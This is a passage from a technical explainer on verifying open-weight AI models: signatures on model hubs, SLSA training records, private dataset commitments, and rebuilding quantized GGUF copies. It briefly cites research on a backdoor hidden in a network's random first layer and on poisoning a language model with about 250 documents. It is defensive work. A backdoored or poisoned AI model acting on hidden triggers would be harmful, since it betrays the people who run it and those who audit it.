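The arrangements differ most in what somebody could do with a stolen account. A thief who got into IBM's Hugging Face account could replace a Granite model's weights but could not sign them, and the Granite signing login alone would not give a thief a way to distribute a tampered model. On Kaggle, the same account both uploads and signs models, so a single stolen password is enough to publish a tampered model with a valid signature. Nesbitt makes the same point about package registries that sign whatever they receive, where a release pushed with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one.

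Separate credentials helped investigators after a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a computer-vision library. Nesbitt recounts that the first malicious releases came out of the project's own release workflow, with valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked token, and its lack of attestations let investigators tell the two batches apart. A user who required attestations would have avoided the second batch but not the first.

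At NVIDIA, an attacker might get a model signed by stealing the account of an employee who can submit models for publication, because the publishing process routinely signs submitted models. A stolen customer account would not help an attacker sign anything.

A thief with access to the Granite or Kaggle account could keep signing models until the owner locked them out. A stolen NVIDIA key would work until users stopped accepting its certificate, and NVIDIA's verification guide includes no step for checking whether the company has revoked that certificate.

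### Signatures on Hugging Face in 2023

The most detailed count of signatures on a model hub predates OMS. Schorlemmer and colleagues compared signing on Hugging Face, Maven Central (Java packages), PyPI (Python packages) and Docker Hub (container images) between 2015 and 2023. Hugging Face stores models as git repositories and lets users sign each commit, or saved change, with their own key. The researchers examined 128,338 models there, leaving out those with restricted access or fewer than five commits.

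The researchers could not check the signatures themselves because Hugging Face stores its users' public keys but does not publish them, and its engineers declined to share them. Instead, they relied on whether the website marked a commit as verified.

Users made 2.02 million commits to these models in 2023 and signed about 1,240 of them, or 0.06%. Hugging Face marked 296 of the signatures as valid. The invalid signatures are not evidence of attacks. The researchers could not tell why they failed without the keys, but on the two registries where they could identify the cause, more than 99% of failures involved a missing, expired or otherwise unusable public key.

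A signed commit is also weaker evidence than a signed model, because the signature covers one change and other commits may be unsigned. The count would have missed any separate signature file that an author uploaded in an unsigned commit.

Signing is more common in ordinary software. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion git commits, almost 300 times the Hugging Face rate. Part of the gap is probably because GitHub automatically signs changes that people make through its website. Few of these signatures involve Sigstore, since the category that covers Sigstore and other certificates contained only 224,639 commits, or 0.02% of the signed ones.

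### What gets publishers to sign

The four registries in Schorlemmer and colleagues' study had very different policies, and their signing rates in 2023 differed just as much.

| Registry | Policy | Signed | Valid, among those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Has required signatures since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a dedicated signing tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Played down signing from 2018 and deprecated it in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
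| Hugging Face | No stated policy | 0.1% | 23.9% |

The researchers conclude that a registry's rules determine how much people sign, and that good tools determine whether they sign correctly. The comparison between Maven Central and PyPI supports the first conclusion well, because both used PGP signatures, so the choice of tool cannot explain the difference in how much people signed.

The evidence from changes over time is weaker. Signing on PyPI fell after the registry removed prompts from its website in March 2018, but the same test found a significant change on Docker Hub, where a PyPI decision should have had no effect. The rise on Docker Hub in 2020 followed an update that made version details and security scans more visible but added no rule about signing. Docker Hub's perfect validity score is also partly a result of the method, because the researchers counted every signature as valid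 on the grounds that Docker Hub's tool does not allow anyone to upload a bad one.

News of attacks seems to have had little effect on signing. In April 2019, hackers broke into Docker Hub and more than 100,000 users had to secure their accounts, yet signing there barely changed in the following months. The researchers also found no significant effect from the SolarWinds attack of 2020, one of the largest supply-chain attacks on record.

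Government advice also produced no visible change in signing rates. The US standards agency NIST published a paper on code signing in January 2018, the cybersecurity agency CISA recommended signing in April 2021, and an executive order on software security followed that May. This guidance covers software in general, but its lack of visible effect gives little reason to expect that advice to sign models would achieve much unless the hubs acted on it.

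On Hugging Face, the chance that a commit is signed rises from 0.07% to 15.1% once somebody has signed an earlier commit to the same model. The researchers attribute this to the effort of getting started. The few people who care about signing could also account for both the first signature and the later ones, in which case making the first signature easier would help less than one might expect from these figures.

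NVIDIA's publishing process and Kaggle's prototype both fit the main finding, since neither lets individual authors decide whether to sign. According to the study, a registry that required signatures and supplied a good tool would get many signatures, most of them valid, though none of the four registries did both. But a hub that did both by signing everything itself would have Kaggle's weakness, and a high signature count would overstate how well its users were protected.

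### What nobody has counted

There appears to be no published count of signed models for 2026. The Hugging Face snapshot used in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) contained 2,942,466 public model records, but that study measured how well publishers document their models. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) surveyed 200 of the most popular quantized-model repositories to see whether an outsider could reproduce the files, and did not report how many were signed.

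A rough count would take little work. Liu and Tsai obtained each repository's file list from Hugging Face without downloading the weights, and the same lists would show which repositories contain a `model.sig`. Counting entries in Sigstore's log would be less useful, because it would miss NVIDIA's models and IBM's newer ones.

Hugging Face had no stated policy on signing in 2024. Sigstore named it as a possible home for the library in 2025, but the company does not appear to have adopted OMS. There is also no public evidence that other large developers of open-weight models, such as Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, sign their releases in this format. Meta's Llama 3.1 has a signature on NGC, but NVIDIA made it.

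No study seems to have measured how often people verify a model's signature, either. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary software. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested 25 package managers, the programs that download and install software libraries. He set up a fake repository that inserted malicious code into genuine packages, and counted the attack as successful if the code ran. He assumed the attacker controlled the repository's web servers but not its signing keys, so a signature check could have stopped the attack.

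Only the Go language's package manager checked signatures by default. Six others could do so if the user configured them, nine had missing or incomplete checks, and nine had no signatures to check. Maven was one of the six. Java developers sign nearly everything they publish on Maven Central because the registry requires it, but Maven doesn't check the signatures unless the user configures it to.

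## Signed records of how a model was trained

An OMS signature shows that the four files in the running example came from the lab, but not which code and data produced them or which earlier model the lab started from. The company may want this information to comply with a dataset's licence, or to check whether a model it runs was trained on data later found to be poisoned. The lab can provide it in a provenance claim.

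Attackers have already targeted those inputs. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) lists several attacks on PyTorch and TensorFlow, two popular frameworks for training models. It also notes 2024 reports that ByteDance had fired an intern for interfering with a training run. A lab that doesn't notice such interference will sign the damaged weights.

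### How SLSA grades a build record

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) comes from ordinary software, where a build turns source code into a runnable program. It offers a format for recording a build, and levels that grade how hard the record is to fake. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels in version 1.2 of the specification.

| Level | What it requires | What forging the record takes |
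|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | There is no record to forge |
| 1 | A record of how the build happened, which may be unsigned or incomplete | Almost no effort |
| 2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| 3 | A hardened platform that keeps builds apart and keeps the signing secrets away from the build's own code | A vulnerability that most attackers could not exploit |

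The levels rate how far the record can be trusted, not the quality of the result, so a level 3 record can truthfully describe a build from bad code.

The difference between levels 2 and 3 matters for the lab because its training job signs its own manifest. Any code that runs in that job, including any package the training script imports, can access the signing credential, so a malicious package could sign a false record. At level 3, the signing happens in a part of the platform that the training code cannot access.

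### Training as a build

In its 2023 proposal, Google argued that SLSA could be applied to models without special extensions for machine learning, but conceded that it needed more work on describing datasets and pretrained models. Google treated training as a build, because it turns input data into output data, and treated the training data as a dependency, like a library that a program includes. Google hoped that users could spot an undertrained model or one trained on bad data. If somebody found a vulnerability in a training framework, developers could look up which models to retrain.

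The comparison fits code better than data. A software library usually has a version number and a maintainer who publishes fixes, but a collection of web pages may have neither. Replacing a bad page also doesn't fix a model that was already trained on that page.

Google released experimental SLSA support for smaller models along with the proposal. Training ran as a job on a hosted build platform, such as GitHub Actions or Google Cloud Build, and the platform issued signed provenance for the model as it would for a program. Google recommended this for training that needed no specialised chips (GPUs or TPUs).

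That rules out the lab's model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. For eight billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that is about 7 × 10^23 operations. A single GPU sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need 57 years, so the lab would have to spread the work over roughly a thousand GPUs for three weeks.

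The lab uses GitHub Actions only to start the training run and sign the result. GitHub can attest to the workflow and the commit it came from, but the training happens on the lab's own cluster, where GitHub can't observe it. The cluster could return any four files, and GitHub's record would look equally valid.

For a record at level 2 or 3, the cluster would have to act as the build platform, with software that monitors each run and signs a record that the people training the model cannot alter. That would protect the lab against a rogue employee, but it would protect the company less, because the lab would still own the platform.

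For now, publishers who want a signed training record have to produce it with tools other than the model-signing library, whose latest version as of May 2026 signs only the list of files. In September 2025, CoSAI listed signed provenance among the library's goals for future releases. A talk at SciPy 2025, a conference on scientific computing in Python, described a plan to extend model signing to datasets and combine it with SLSA and model cards (the descriptive pages that publishers write for their models), so that people could query which datasets were used to train a given model.

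### A record for the lab's model

Suppose the lab trains in two stages. The long first stage produces a base model that can continue any text, and the second fine-tunes it to follow instructions. An abridged SLSA record for the second stage, with invented values, could look like this:

```
{
  "subject": [
    { "name": "example-model", "digest": { "sha256": "7d10c4..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": ".../provenance/v1",
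  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "externalParameters": {
        "workflow": ".github/workflows/release.yml",
        "seed": 20260917
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "training-code",   "digest": { "gitCommit": "3fa92e..." } },
        { "name": "dialogues",       "digest": { "sha256": "b80c55..." } },
        { "name": "safety-examples", "digest": { "sha256": "19e7d2..." } },
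        { "name": "base-model",      "digest": { "sha256": "e4410b..." } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": { "builder": { "id": ".../github-hosted" } }
  }
}
```

This record is an in-toto statement, like an OMS signature. Its subject is the same root digest as in the lab's OMS signature, so a verifier can tell that both describe the same model. GitHub supplies the builder and the commit, and the lab's own workflow reports the rest.

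| Field | Who could falsify it | What a verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model digest | Anyone who controls the cluster, by handing over files from a different run | That the digest matches the files, but not that this run made them |
| Builder | GitHub, or a thief with its signing credentials | That the signature comes from the builder it names |
| Code commit | GitHub. The lab cannot change the entry, but its workflow can download and run other code | What the code at that commit does, if the code is public |
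| Dataset digests | The lab, or anyone who controls its training code | That a public dataset has that digest, but not that the lab trained on it |
| Base-model digest | The same people | That it matches a signed release of the base model, but not that the lab started from it |
| Seed | The same people | Very little, in most cases |

Outsiders care most about the dataset entries, and the lab writes those itself. A lab that trained on pirated books could list two respectable datasets and leave the books out.

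SLSA 1.2 also has levels for source repositories, which version 1.0 had dropped. SLSA (2025) gives an example of a signed summary in which a program called gittuf records that one commit of sigstore-js, Sigstore's JavaScript library, met source level 3. A build record can then name that commit, so a verifier can trace the finished file back to the protections on the code.

The seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices, is worth recording because Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa hid a backdoor in a network's random first layer. If the record gave the seed and the rule for generating that layer, a verifier could regenerate the layer and compare it with the model's weights. Someone who had planted the backdoor would almost certainly have no seed that produced their version of the layer.

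Even an accurate dataset digest doesn't show that the data is clean. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a language model. In a collection of 15 million documents, that is less than 0.002%. If someone later finds the poisoned documents, the digest helps identify which models were trained on them.

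### Why a verifier cannot simply train the model again

With ordinary software, a sceptic can rebuild the program from the recorded source and compare digests. SLSA accepts a later rebuild as one way to establish a record at level 2. Rebuilding works well where people have put in the effort to support it. Liu and Tsai cite statistics from Debian, a version of Linux, showing that about 96.9% of the packages in one release rebuild to identical bytes on ordinary PC processors.

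Training rarely repeats this exactly, mostly because of rounding. In a common 16-bit number format, the numbers just above 2,048 are two apart, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions:

(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048

2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050

A GPU splits each long sum among thousands of small processors, and the order in which it combines their results can vary from run to run, which slightly changes the rounding. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so these differences build up. After many thousands of steps, two runs of the same training have different weights and therefore unrelated digests, even if the models are equally good. Developers can force a fixed order, but this slows training. Even then, a verifier would need the same chips in the same arrangement, the same software and three weeks on a thousand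 GPUs.

The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* concludes that an auditor cannot be sure a given set of weights came from a given set of inputs. Accepting weights that are close to the originals would help, but it would also give a cheater some room to hide a change.

Proofs of training are meant to supply the missing evidence. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe a method by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud in which the trainer gives a verifier a transcript of the run, intended to convince them that a particular algorithm, dataset and settings produced the model. The verifier also needs the whole dataset, which a regulator might get but few labs would give to a customer.

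Zero-knowledge proofs let a trainer prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. Researchers have built them for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and for neural networks, but the proofs are either very large or very slow to produce. As of May 2025, Meiklejohn and colleagues knew of no system that had scaled to large models. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) sketch a whole pipeline with a zero-knowledge proof for each step and a cryptographic commitment to each piece of data that passes between steps.

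If such proofs became practical, others could verify the dataset digests in the lab's record without having to trust the lab. The proofs still would not show that the lab had a right to use the data.

### Committing to a dataset without publishing it

Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a method that needs fewer resources, in which the lab publishes a short cryptographic commitment to its training data. The lab can later prove to anyone who asks whether a particular item is on the committed list, without revealing the other items. An item can be a single document or a whole dataset.

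An ordinary Merkle tree is not private enough for this. An inclusion proof contains the digests of neighbouring entries, and anyone who guesses a neighbour's contents can hash the guess and compare. The construction therefore hides both what each entry says and where it sits:

1. The lab generates a secret key and a public key.
2. For each item *D*, it uses the secret key to compute a position in the tree that looks random to everyone else.
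3. It draws a fresh random number *u* and stores H(*D*, *u*) at that position. Without *u*, nobody can test a guess about the item.
4. It publishes the public key and the root of the tree.

The position comes from a verifiable random function, whose output only the keyholder can compute but anyone can check. In the notation used above for Ed25519, the secret key is a number *k* and the public key is *K* = [*k*]*B*. A hash function turns the item *D* into a point *P* on the curve. The lab computes *V* = [*k*]*P*, and the hash of *V* is the position. To prove that it used the right *k*, the lab picks a random number *r* and computes

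*s* = H(*D*, [*r*]*B*, [*r*]*P*)

*t* = *r* − *sk*

The verifier receives *V*, *s* and *t*, and checks that

*s* = H(*D*, [*t*]*B* + [*s*]*K*, [*t*]*P* + [*s*]*V*)

For an honest lab, [*t*]*B* + [*s*]*K* is [*r* − *sk*]*B* + [*sk*]*B*, which equals [*r*]*B*. The same cancellation turns the last part into [*r*]*P*, so the two hashes agree. If the lab had used a different number to compute *V*, in order to send the query to an empty position, the last part would not equal [*r*]*P*. Each item can therefore be in only one place.

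This makes absence provable. Suppose positions are only four bits long and the lab has stored three items, at 0010, 0111 and 1100. The tree joins the first two under a node labelled 0, the beginning they share. A publisher asks about a novel whose position is 0101. The lab shows the node labelled 0 and its two branches, which lead to 0010 and 0111. Neither leads to 0101, so the novel is not on the list. The digest of each node covers the labels of its branches, which stops the lab from concealing one. (The paper's pseudocode attaches the two checks to the wrong answers, testing for absence when the lab reports that an item is present. An implementer should swap them.)

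Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the process using existing code for Parakeet, a registry designed for WhatsApp. Committing to 100 million entries, the most the in-memory version could handle, took 96 seconds, and producing or checking a proof took tens of microseconds. They think storing the tree on disk would allow billions of entries, which a large language model would probably need if each document counted as one. Fine-tuning is an easier case. Someone who fine-tunes an existing model on a few hundred images could show that none of them came from a particular artist, and leave questions about the base model to whoever trained it.

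The lab could put the commitment in a bill of materials, a list of components published with the model. If the lab signed that file through Sigstore, the log entry would show when it was signed, and the lab could not substitute a different list without being noticed after someone sued.

Nothing proves that the lab trained the model on the listed data. A lab could commit to one collection and train on another, and every proof would still verify. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining the commitment with a proof of training or with trusted hardware. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (October 2025) still listed efficiently binding data attestations to the resulting model as an open problem.

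The proofs also cover only exact copies, so a novel with one altered comma counts as a different item. The lab could truthfully prove that the publisher's edition was not on the list even if a slightly different scan of it was. Only the lab holds the secret key, so it can refuse to answer, although a refusal might look bad in court.

### From the trainer to the company's registry

A provenance record is one of several attestations that a model can collect on its way to a user. Bean, again as ralphbean, followed a model along such a route. With the lab and the company in the main roles, it goes like this:

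| Stage | Who signs | What they add |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The lab | An OMS signature |
| Before release | The lab | A SLSA record and a bill of materials |
| Upload | The model hub | An OMS signature on the files it received |
| Download | The company's security team | Its own OMS signature and a summary of its checks |
| Internal registry | The company's registry | Another OMS signature |
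| Testing | The company's quality team | Its test results |

Before the model goes live, the company's serving system checks the attestations from the security and quality teams. The hub's step is hypothetical for now because Hugging Face doesn't support it, though support is on the project's roadmap.

Each attestation is a separate Sigstore bundle that identifies the model by its root digest. The lab's original signature doesn't cover the attestations, because adding one would then invalidate it. Leaving them out also lets the security team drop some of the lab's attestations before passing the model on, perhaps because they reveal details the rest of the company doesn't need. If the signature covered them, the team would have to keep them all or discard the signature too.

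A container registry needs the same separation because a single digest identifies the model and everything packaged with it. To keep each new test result from changing that digest, ralphbean recommends storing each attestation as its own item with a link to the model.

CoSAI sees it as an advantage that publishers can add fields, such as a model card, to the signed statement. ralphbean opposes adding fields for anything that a separate attestation could express. Separate attestations seem better for facts that may change, because the lab can issue a corrected benchmark score without signing the model again. A fact that the lab never wants anyone to strip out, such as a licence, is safer if the model's signature covers it. The lab can do this without a new field by putting the fact in an ordinary file in the model's folder.

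### One summary in place of many checks

By the end of this route, a careful server would have to check half a dozen signatures, each against the identity that should have made it, and have a list of which builders and repositories to accept. Few people make such checks even for ordinary software, according to Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026). Kubernetes has signed its container images for years, but the signature shows only that an image went through the official release process. Projects can attach SLSA records of how they built their images, but to check those, a user has to know each project's builder, signing identity and source repository.

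Kubernetes has therefore turned to verification summaries, a format that SLSA also defines. One party checks all the evidence against a written policy and signs the result. GitLab's *Generate SLSA Verification Summary Attestation (VSA)* describes the benefit as delegation, because a user can rely on a trusted party's decision without access to the attestations behind it. This also suits a lab whose full training record is confidential.

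Based on the schema in SLSA's *Verification Summary*, the company's security team might sign this:

```
{
  "subject": [
    { "name": "example-model", "digest": { "sha256": "7d10c4..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": ".../verification_summary/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "verifier": { "id": "example-company/model-security" },
    "timeVerified": "2026-12-01T09:30:00Z",
    "resourceUri": "example-company/registry/example-model",
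    "policy": { "uri": "example-company/policies/models-v7" },
    "inputAttestations": [ ... ],
    "verificationResult": "PASSED",
    "verifiedLevels": [ "SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_1" ]
  }
}
```

The server now checks one signature from an identity it already knows, confirms that the result is a pass, and compares the digest with that of its own files. The level is only 1 because the training ran on a cluster that the lab controls.

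The server has to trust the team that signs the summary. Anyone who steals that team's login can sign a passing summary for a tampered model, and the server will not check the lab's own signature. Summaries also become outdated. One signed before 22 November 2026 may rely on a forged Sigstore signature that a verifier with the Ed25519 fix would now reject. The company can limit the damage by rejecting old summaries and repeating the checks, but it can repeat them only if someone kept the original attestations.

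### Plans for fuller records

Several groups have proposed going beyond a signature on the model's files. CoSAI's plan for adopting signing has three maturity levels. At the first, a publisher signs the model as a single package. At the second, signatures link each model to the models and other components that went into it, so a quantized copy would point back to the lab's original. At the third, structured records describe the training and the model's properties, and software decides automatically whether to accept the model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) argues for a similar gate that admits a model only after checking signed claims about its training and release, and records each decision.

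NVIDIA's and IBM's signatures are at the first level. CoSAI expects publishers at different levels to coexist for a long time and wants verifiers to "gracefully degrade" when a supplier provides less evidence. This advice is risky because an attacker who deletes a model's training record makes the model look like the work of a less advanced publisher. A company should decide in advance what evidence it requires from each supplier and treat anything less as a failure.

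CycloneDX, now the international standard ECMA-424, is a format for listing a product's components. Its machine-learning version can name a model's datasets, base model and software. Such lists are needed because dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked, according to research cited in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Although signing such a list doesn't make it true, anyone can sign one, and the lab does so on the route described above. Sharif is therefore too harsh in objecting that CycloneDX and its rival SPDX only document a model's history and provide no cryptographic verification.

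Sharif's own proposal has the same difficulty. It is a single-author draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards but has not adopted this draft. The first version, from March 2026, describes a chain of signed records for the training data, the weights, any quantized copy, the deployment on a server and finally each answer the model gives. Each record contains the digest of the one before, so an auditor could trace an answer back to the training data. The sample record for the data includes `"all_licensed": true` and `"documents_flagged": 0`, but an auditor has only the provider's word for both.

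The draft's data commitment is also weaker than Meiklejohn and colleagues' construction. It uses an ordinary Merkle tree of document digests, so a proof about one document reveals its neighbour's digest, and the lab has no efficient way to prove that a document is absent. The signing keys depend on a root key that the provider keeps for years, and the draft specifies no public log. According to the draft, a thief with the root key could forge the whole chain.

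*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes an Intel prototype that makes the most serious attempt to stop the trainer from lying about how a model was trained. It runs the training inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that is isolated from the machine's operator. Software there hashes every input and output, monitors the run and signs a record with a key that the hardware generates. Each record includes the digests of the records for its inputs, which links a model to its data. The records use C2PA, the media-provenance format that CoSAI decided against in favor of OMS. Atlas stores them in a modified copy of Rekor that rejects any record without valid signatures and hardware measurements.

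| Proposal | What it is | Whose word a verifier takes for the training data |
|---|---|---|
| CoSAI's levels | A plan for adopting signing in stages | Whoever signs the training record |
| CycloneDX | A standard format for a list of components | Whoever writes the list |
| IETF draft | A proposed chain of records from data to answers | The model's provider |
| Atlas | A research prototype | The hardware maker, and whoever approved the measured software |

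Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model from 2018, and a second model that ranks search results. Atlas added less than 8% to the training time. They call the measurements preliminary, and they did not consider physical attacks on the hardware. The prototype protects the main processor and the data passing between it and the GPUs, but support for verifying the GPUs themselves was still poor. They left training across many machines for future work. Atlas would therefore not be able to handle the lab's run on a thousand GPUs, and neither could Google's generator in 2023.

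## Quantized copies that the original signature does not cover

The company in the running example runs a four-bit copy made by a third party, as people who run models on their own hardware usually do. Even an honestly made copy cannot pass a check against the lab's signature. In October 2026, Liu and Tsai examined a different check for such copies, which repeats the conversion and compares the results.

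### How sixteen bits become four

Four bits can distinguish only 16 values. A single set of 16 values for the whole model would be far too coarse, so quantizers split the weights into small blocks and give each block its own scale. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, sets out the arithmetic for Q4_0, a simple format with 32 weights to a block. The quantizer divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result to a whole number from −8 to 7 and stores that number, called the code. The program that runs the model multiplies the code by the scale again. With a scale of 0.1, four weights might come out like this:

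| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Code | Weight in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| −0.31 | −3.1 | −3 | −0.3 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.7 |

The first and third weights end up with the same code, so nobody can work backwards from the copy to the original.

Newer formats are more elaborate. Hugging Face describes Q4_K, which groups eight blocks of 32 weights into a superblock. Each block has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum, which is an offset for blocks whose weights are not centred on zero. The 256 codes take up 128 bytes, the scales and minimums take up 12, and two factors for the whole superblock take up 4. The total is 144 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight.

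Q4_K_M uses Q4_K for most of the model and more bits for some parts. When Kurt applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, a model about the size of the lab's, the file shrank from 14.96 to about 4.6 gibibytes. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7.32 to 7.56, and the score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 77.6% to 77.4%. A good copy therefore behaves much like the original, but a tampered copy might too.

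### One file with a new digest

Most of these copies are in GGUF, a file format used by llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for quantizing and running models. According to Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the format's specification, one GGUF file should contain everything a program needs to load the model. The file starts with a short header and a list of named metadata fields, which hold the tokenizer and the chat template. A list of the model's tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up its layers) follows, with the format of each, and the weights come last.

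The lab's four signed files thus become a single file whose digest is not in the lab's manifest. A digest also doesn't show how two files are related, so the company cannot tell a faithful copy of the lab's model from a copy of a different model.

GGUF has metadata fields for the name of the person who quantized the model and for the name, author and web address of the parent model. Anyone can enter any value in these fields, and none of the standard fields holds the parent's digest.

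The third party could sign the copy, and the company would then know who made it. But the signature would still be valid if the third party had planted a backdoor. A provenance claim that names the lab's model and the conversion program has the same weakness, because the third party writes the claim. Someone has to repeat the conversion to check it.

Software developers call this approach reproducible builds. It is impractical for training, but llama.cpp quantizes models on an ordinary processor without any training. Quantization is therefore the step in a model's history where this kind of check is most realistic.

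### The census of 198 repositories

Liu and Tsai wanted to know whether an outsider could find everything needed to repeat a conversion to GGUF. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that had no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each repository, preferably in Q4_K_M, read its header and metadata without downloading the rest, and searched the model cards.

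| What a rebuilder needs | Repositories that provide it |
|---|---|
| The full-precision weights and any calibration file | 148 |
| The llama.cpp release, in the model card | 19 |
| The build environment: compiler, processor type and floating-point settings | 0 |

A calibration file, or imatrix, records which weights matter most when the model processes some sample text, so the quantizer can round those weights more carefully.

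The figure of 148 is generous because it counts any repository that names a base model with public weights. For a fine-tuned model, those weights predate the fine-tuning. Only 111 repositories pass if they must include a full-precision GGUF file themselves. Of the 19 cards that give a release, 18 come from two publishers who use standard templates. Sixty cards mention particular processors or platforms, but only for running the model.

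Liu and Tsai report that outsiders can verify 0 of 198 repositories, a finding based on missing records rather than on attempts to rebuild the models. Part of this result was certain in advance, because GGUF has no standard field for the build environment. The specification does allow custom fields, so publishers could already record the environment there.

For 44 of the 198 files, including 23 in simpler formats such as Q4_0 and the 8-bit Q8_0, nobody has shown that the environment affects the result. A verifier can also guess the environment and check whether the bytes match. This worked for three of the sampled files in the trial described below, so a determined outsider could rebuild at least 3 of the 198, though nobody knows how many more.

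Some publishers also document their builds outside the places that Liu and Tsai searched. IBM's public code repository, *gguf*, contains the automated jobs that make IBM's quantized Granite models. It lists the llama.cpp release for each recent language model and gives compiler flags for building the tools by hand.

### What it took to rebuild eight files

For the trial, Liu and Tsai picked four repositories from the sample, all published by bartowski and based on Qwen models with 0.8 billion to 7 billion weights. Each contains the full-precision GGUF file, the calibration file, and copies in Q4_K_M and Q8_0, and its card lists the llama.cpp release. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce the eight quantized copies using only the information on the cards. Only the Q8_0 copy of the 7-billion-weight model matched.

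The cards left out two settings. The first is the recipe, which assigns a format to each tensor. "Q4_K_M" is the name of a standard recipe, but for the three newer models bartowski had departed from it, for example by keeping some tensors at 32 bits. The second is floating-point contraction, a compiler setting that affects rounding. For the Q4_K_M copy of the smallest model, which has 335 tensors, the number of matching tensors depended on both:

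| Build of llama.cpp | Standard recipe | bartowski's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| arm64 (recent Macs, for example), default settings | 140 | 193 |
| arm64, contraction off | 260 | 335 |
| x86 (most PCs and servers), contraction on or off | 260 | 335 |

With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched on x86 and five on arm64. The extra two failures on arm64 were Q8_0 copies in which a single tensor differed. That tensor contained all-zero blocks, for which the two kinds of processor store different codes, so the digests differ even though the weights are numerically the same.

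The researchers could not fully reproduce the remaining file, the Q4_K_M copy of the 7-billion-weight model. Its llama.cpp release dates from a time when the program was compiled to suit the processor of the machine compiling it. The best of the six builds they tried reproduced 170 of 339 tensors.

A verifier could have found both omitted settings for the recent files. The header of the published copy lists the format of each tensor, and a recent x86 build has contraction off by default. A verifier with an ordinary PC could therefore have rebuilt three of the Q4_K_M files without asking bartowski. Liu and Tsai rebuilt all 23 published formats of the smallest model with the recipe and none without it, and they saw the same pattern in a Granite model.

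These tests started from bartowski's 16-bit GGUF file, whereas the lab in the example signs a safetensors file. A verifier has to link the two, or the quantizer could swap in different weights during the conversion to GGUF. For one model, Liu and Tsai also repeated that conversion from the developer's original weights and got bartowski's 16-bit file exactly. They needed the same version of the converter, because a newer one produced the same weights but different metadata.

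The comparison of quantized files covered only the tensors, because the quantizing program writes local file paths into the metadata, so whole files would differ even when their tensors matched. A company that used this method would miss a change to the chat template, which is also in the metadata, so it should compare the template separately.

### How a compiler setting changes the weights

A computer normally rounds after each operation. Many processors can also calculate *a* × *b* + *c* in one go and round only at the end, and a compiler may merge the two operations to save time. This merging is floating-point contraction. In decimal arithmetic with three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives two different answers:

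Two roundings: 1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088, which rounds to 5.61, and 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.0100

One rounding: 5.6088 − 5.60 = 0.0088, which needs no rounding

The differences in real calculations are far smaller, but quantizers are sensitive to them. For each block, llama.cpp tries several scales and keeps the one that reproduces the original weights most closely. When two scales are almost equally good, a rounding difference can change which one it keeps, and a different scale can change the codes. For example, a weight of 0.35 is 3.497 steps at a scale of 0.1001, which rounds to code 3, but 3.504 steps at a scale of 0.0999, which rounds to code 4.

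Liu and Tsai quantized one file with the same llama.cpp release on an arm64 and an x86 machine. Each machine produced identical bytes ten times in a row, but the two machines' outputs differed in every format except Q8_0, which involves no search for a scale. When they compiled both programs with the option `-ffp-contract=off`, the outputs matched in all four formats.

Turning contraction off barely affected quality. Perplexity rose 0.06%, from 10.744 to 10.750, which is within the uncertainty of the measurement. This was a single test of one model in one format, but the rise is tiny next to the loss of about 3% from quantization in Kurt's test.

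Before Liu and Tsai's work, a llama.cpp contributor had already identified the cause and proposed, in July 2026, to turn contraction off by default. The project had not adopted the change by September.

Ordinary software builds often differ only in details such as timestamps and folder names, which a verifier can strip out before comparing them. Quantized copies differ in the weights themselves, so stripping out such details does not make them match. The people who quantize a model therefore have to agree on a setting or record the one they used.

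### A record that others can check

Liu and Tsai want the quantizer to sign a list of everything that went into the copy. They call this a manifest, although it lists inputs, whereas an OMS manifest lists the model's own files. SLSA's format for build records already has room for all of it. For the lab's model, an abridged record with invented values might look like this:

```
{
  "subject": [
    { "name": "example-model-Q4_K_M.gguf", "digest": { "sha256": "52fa08..." } }
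  ],
  "predicateType": ".../provenance/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "externalParameters": {
        "tensorFormats": { "token_embd.weight": "Q6_K", ... },
        "compilerFlags": "-ffp-contract=off",
        "architecture": "x86_64"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "example-model",          "digest": { "sha256": "7d10c4..." } },
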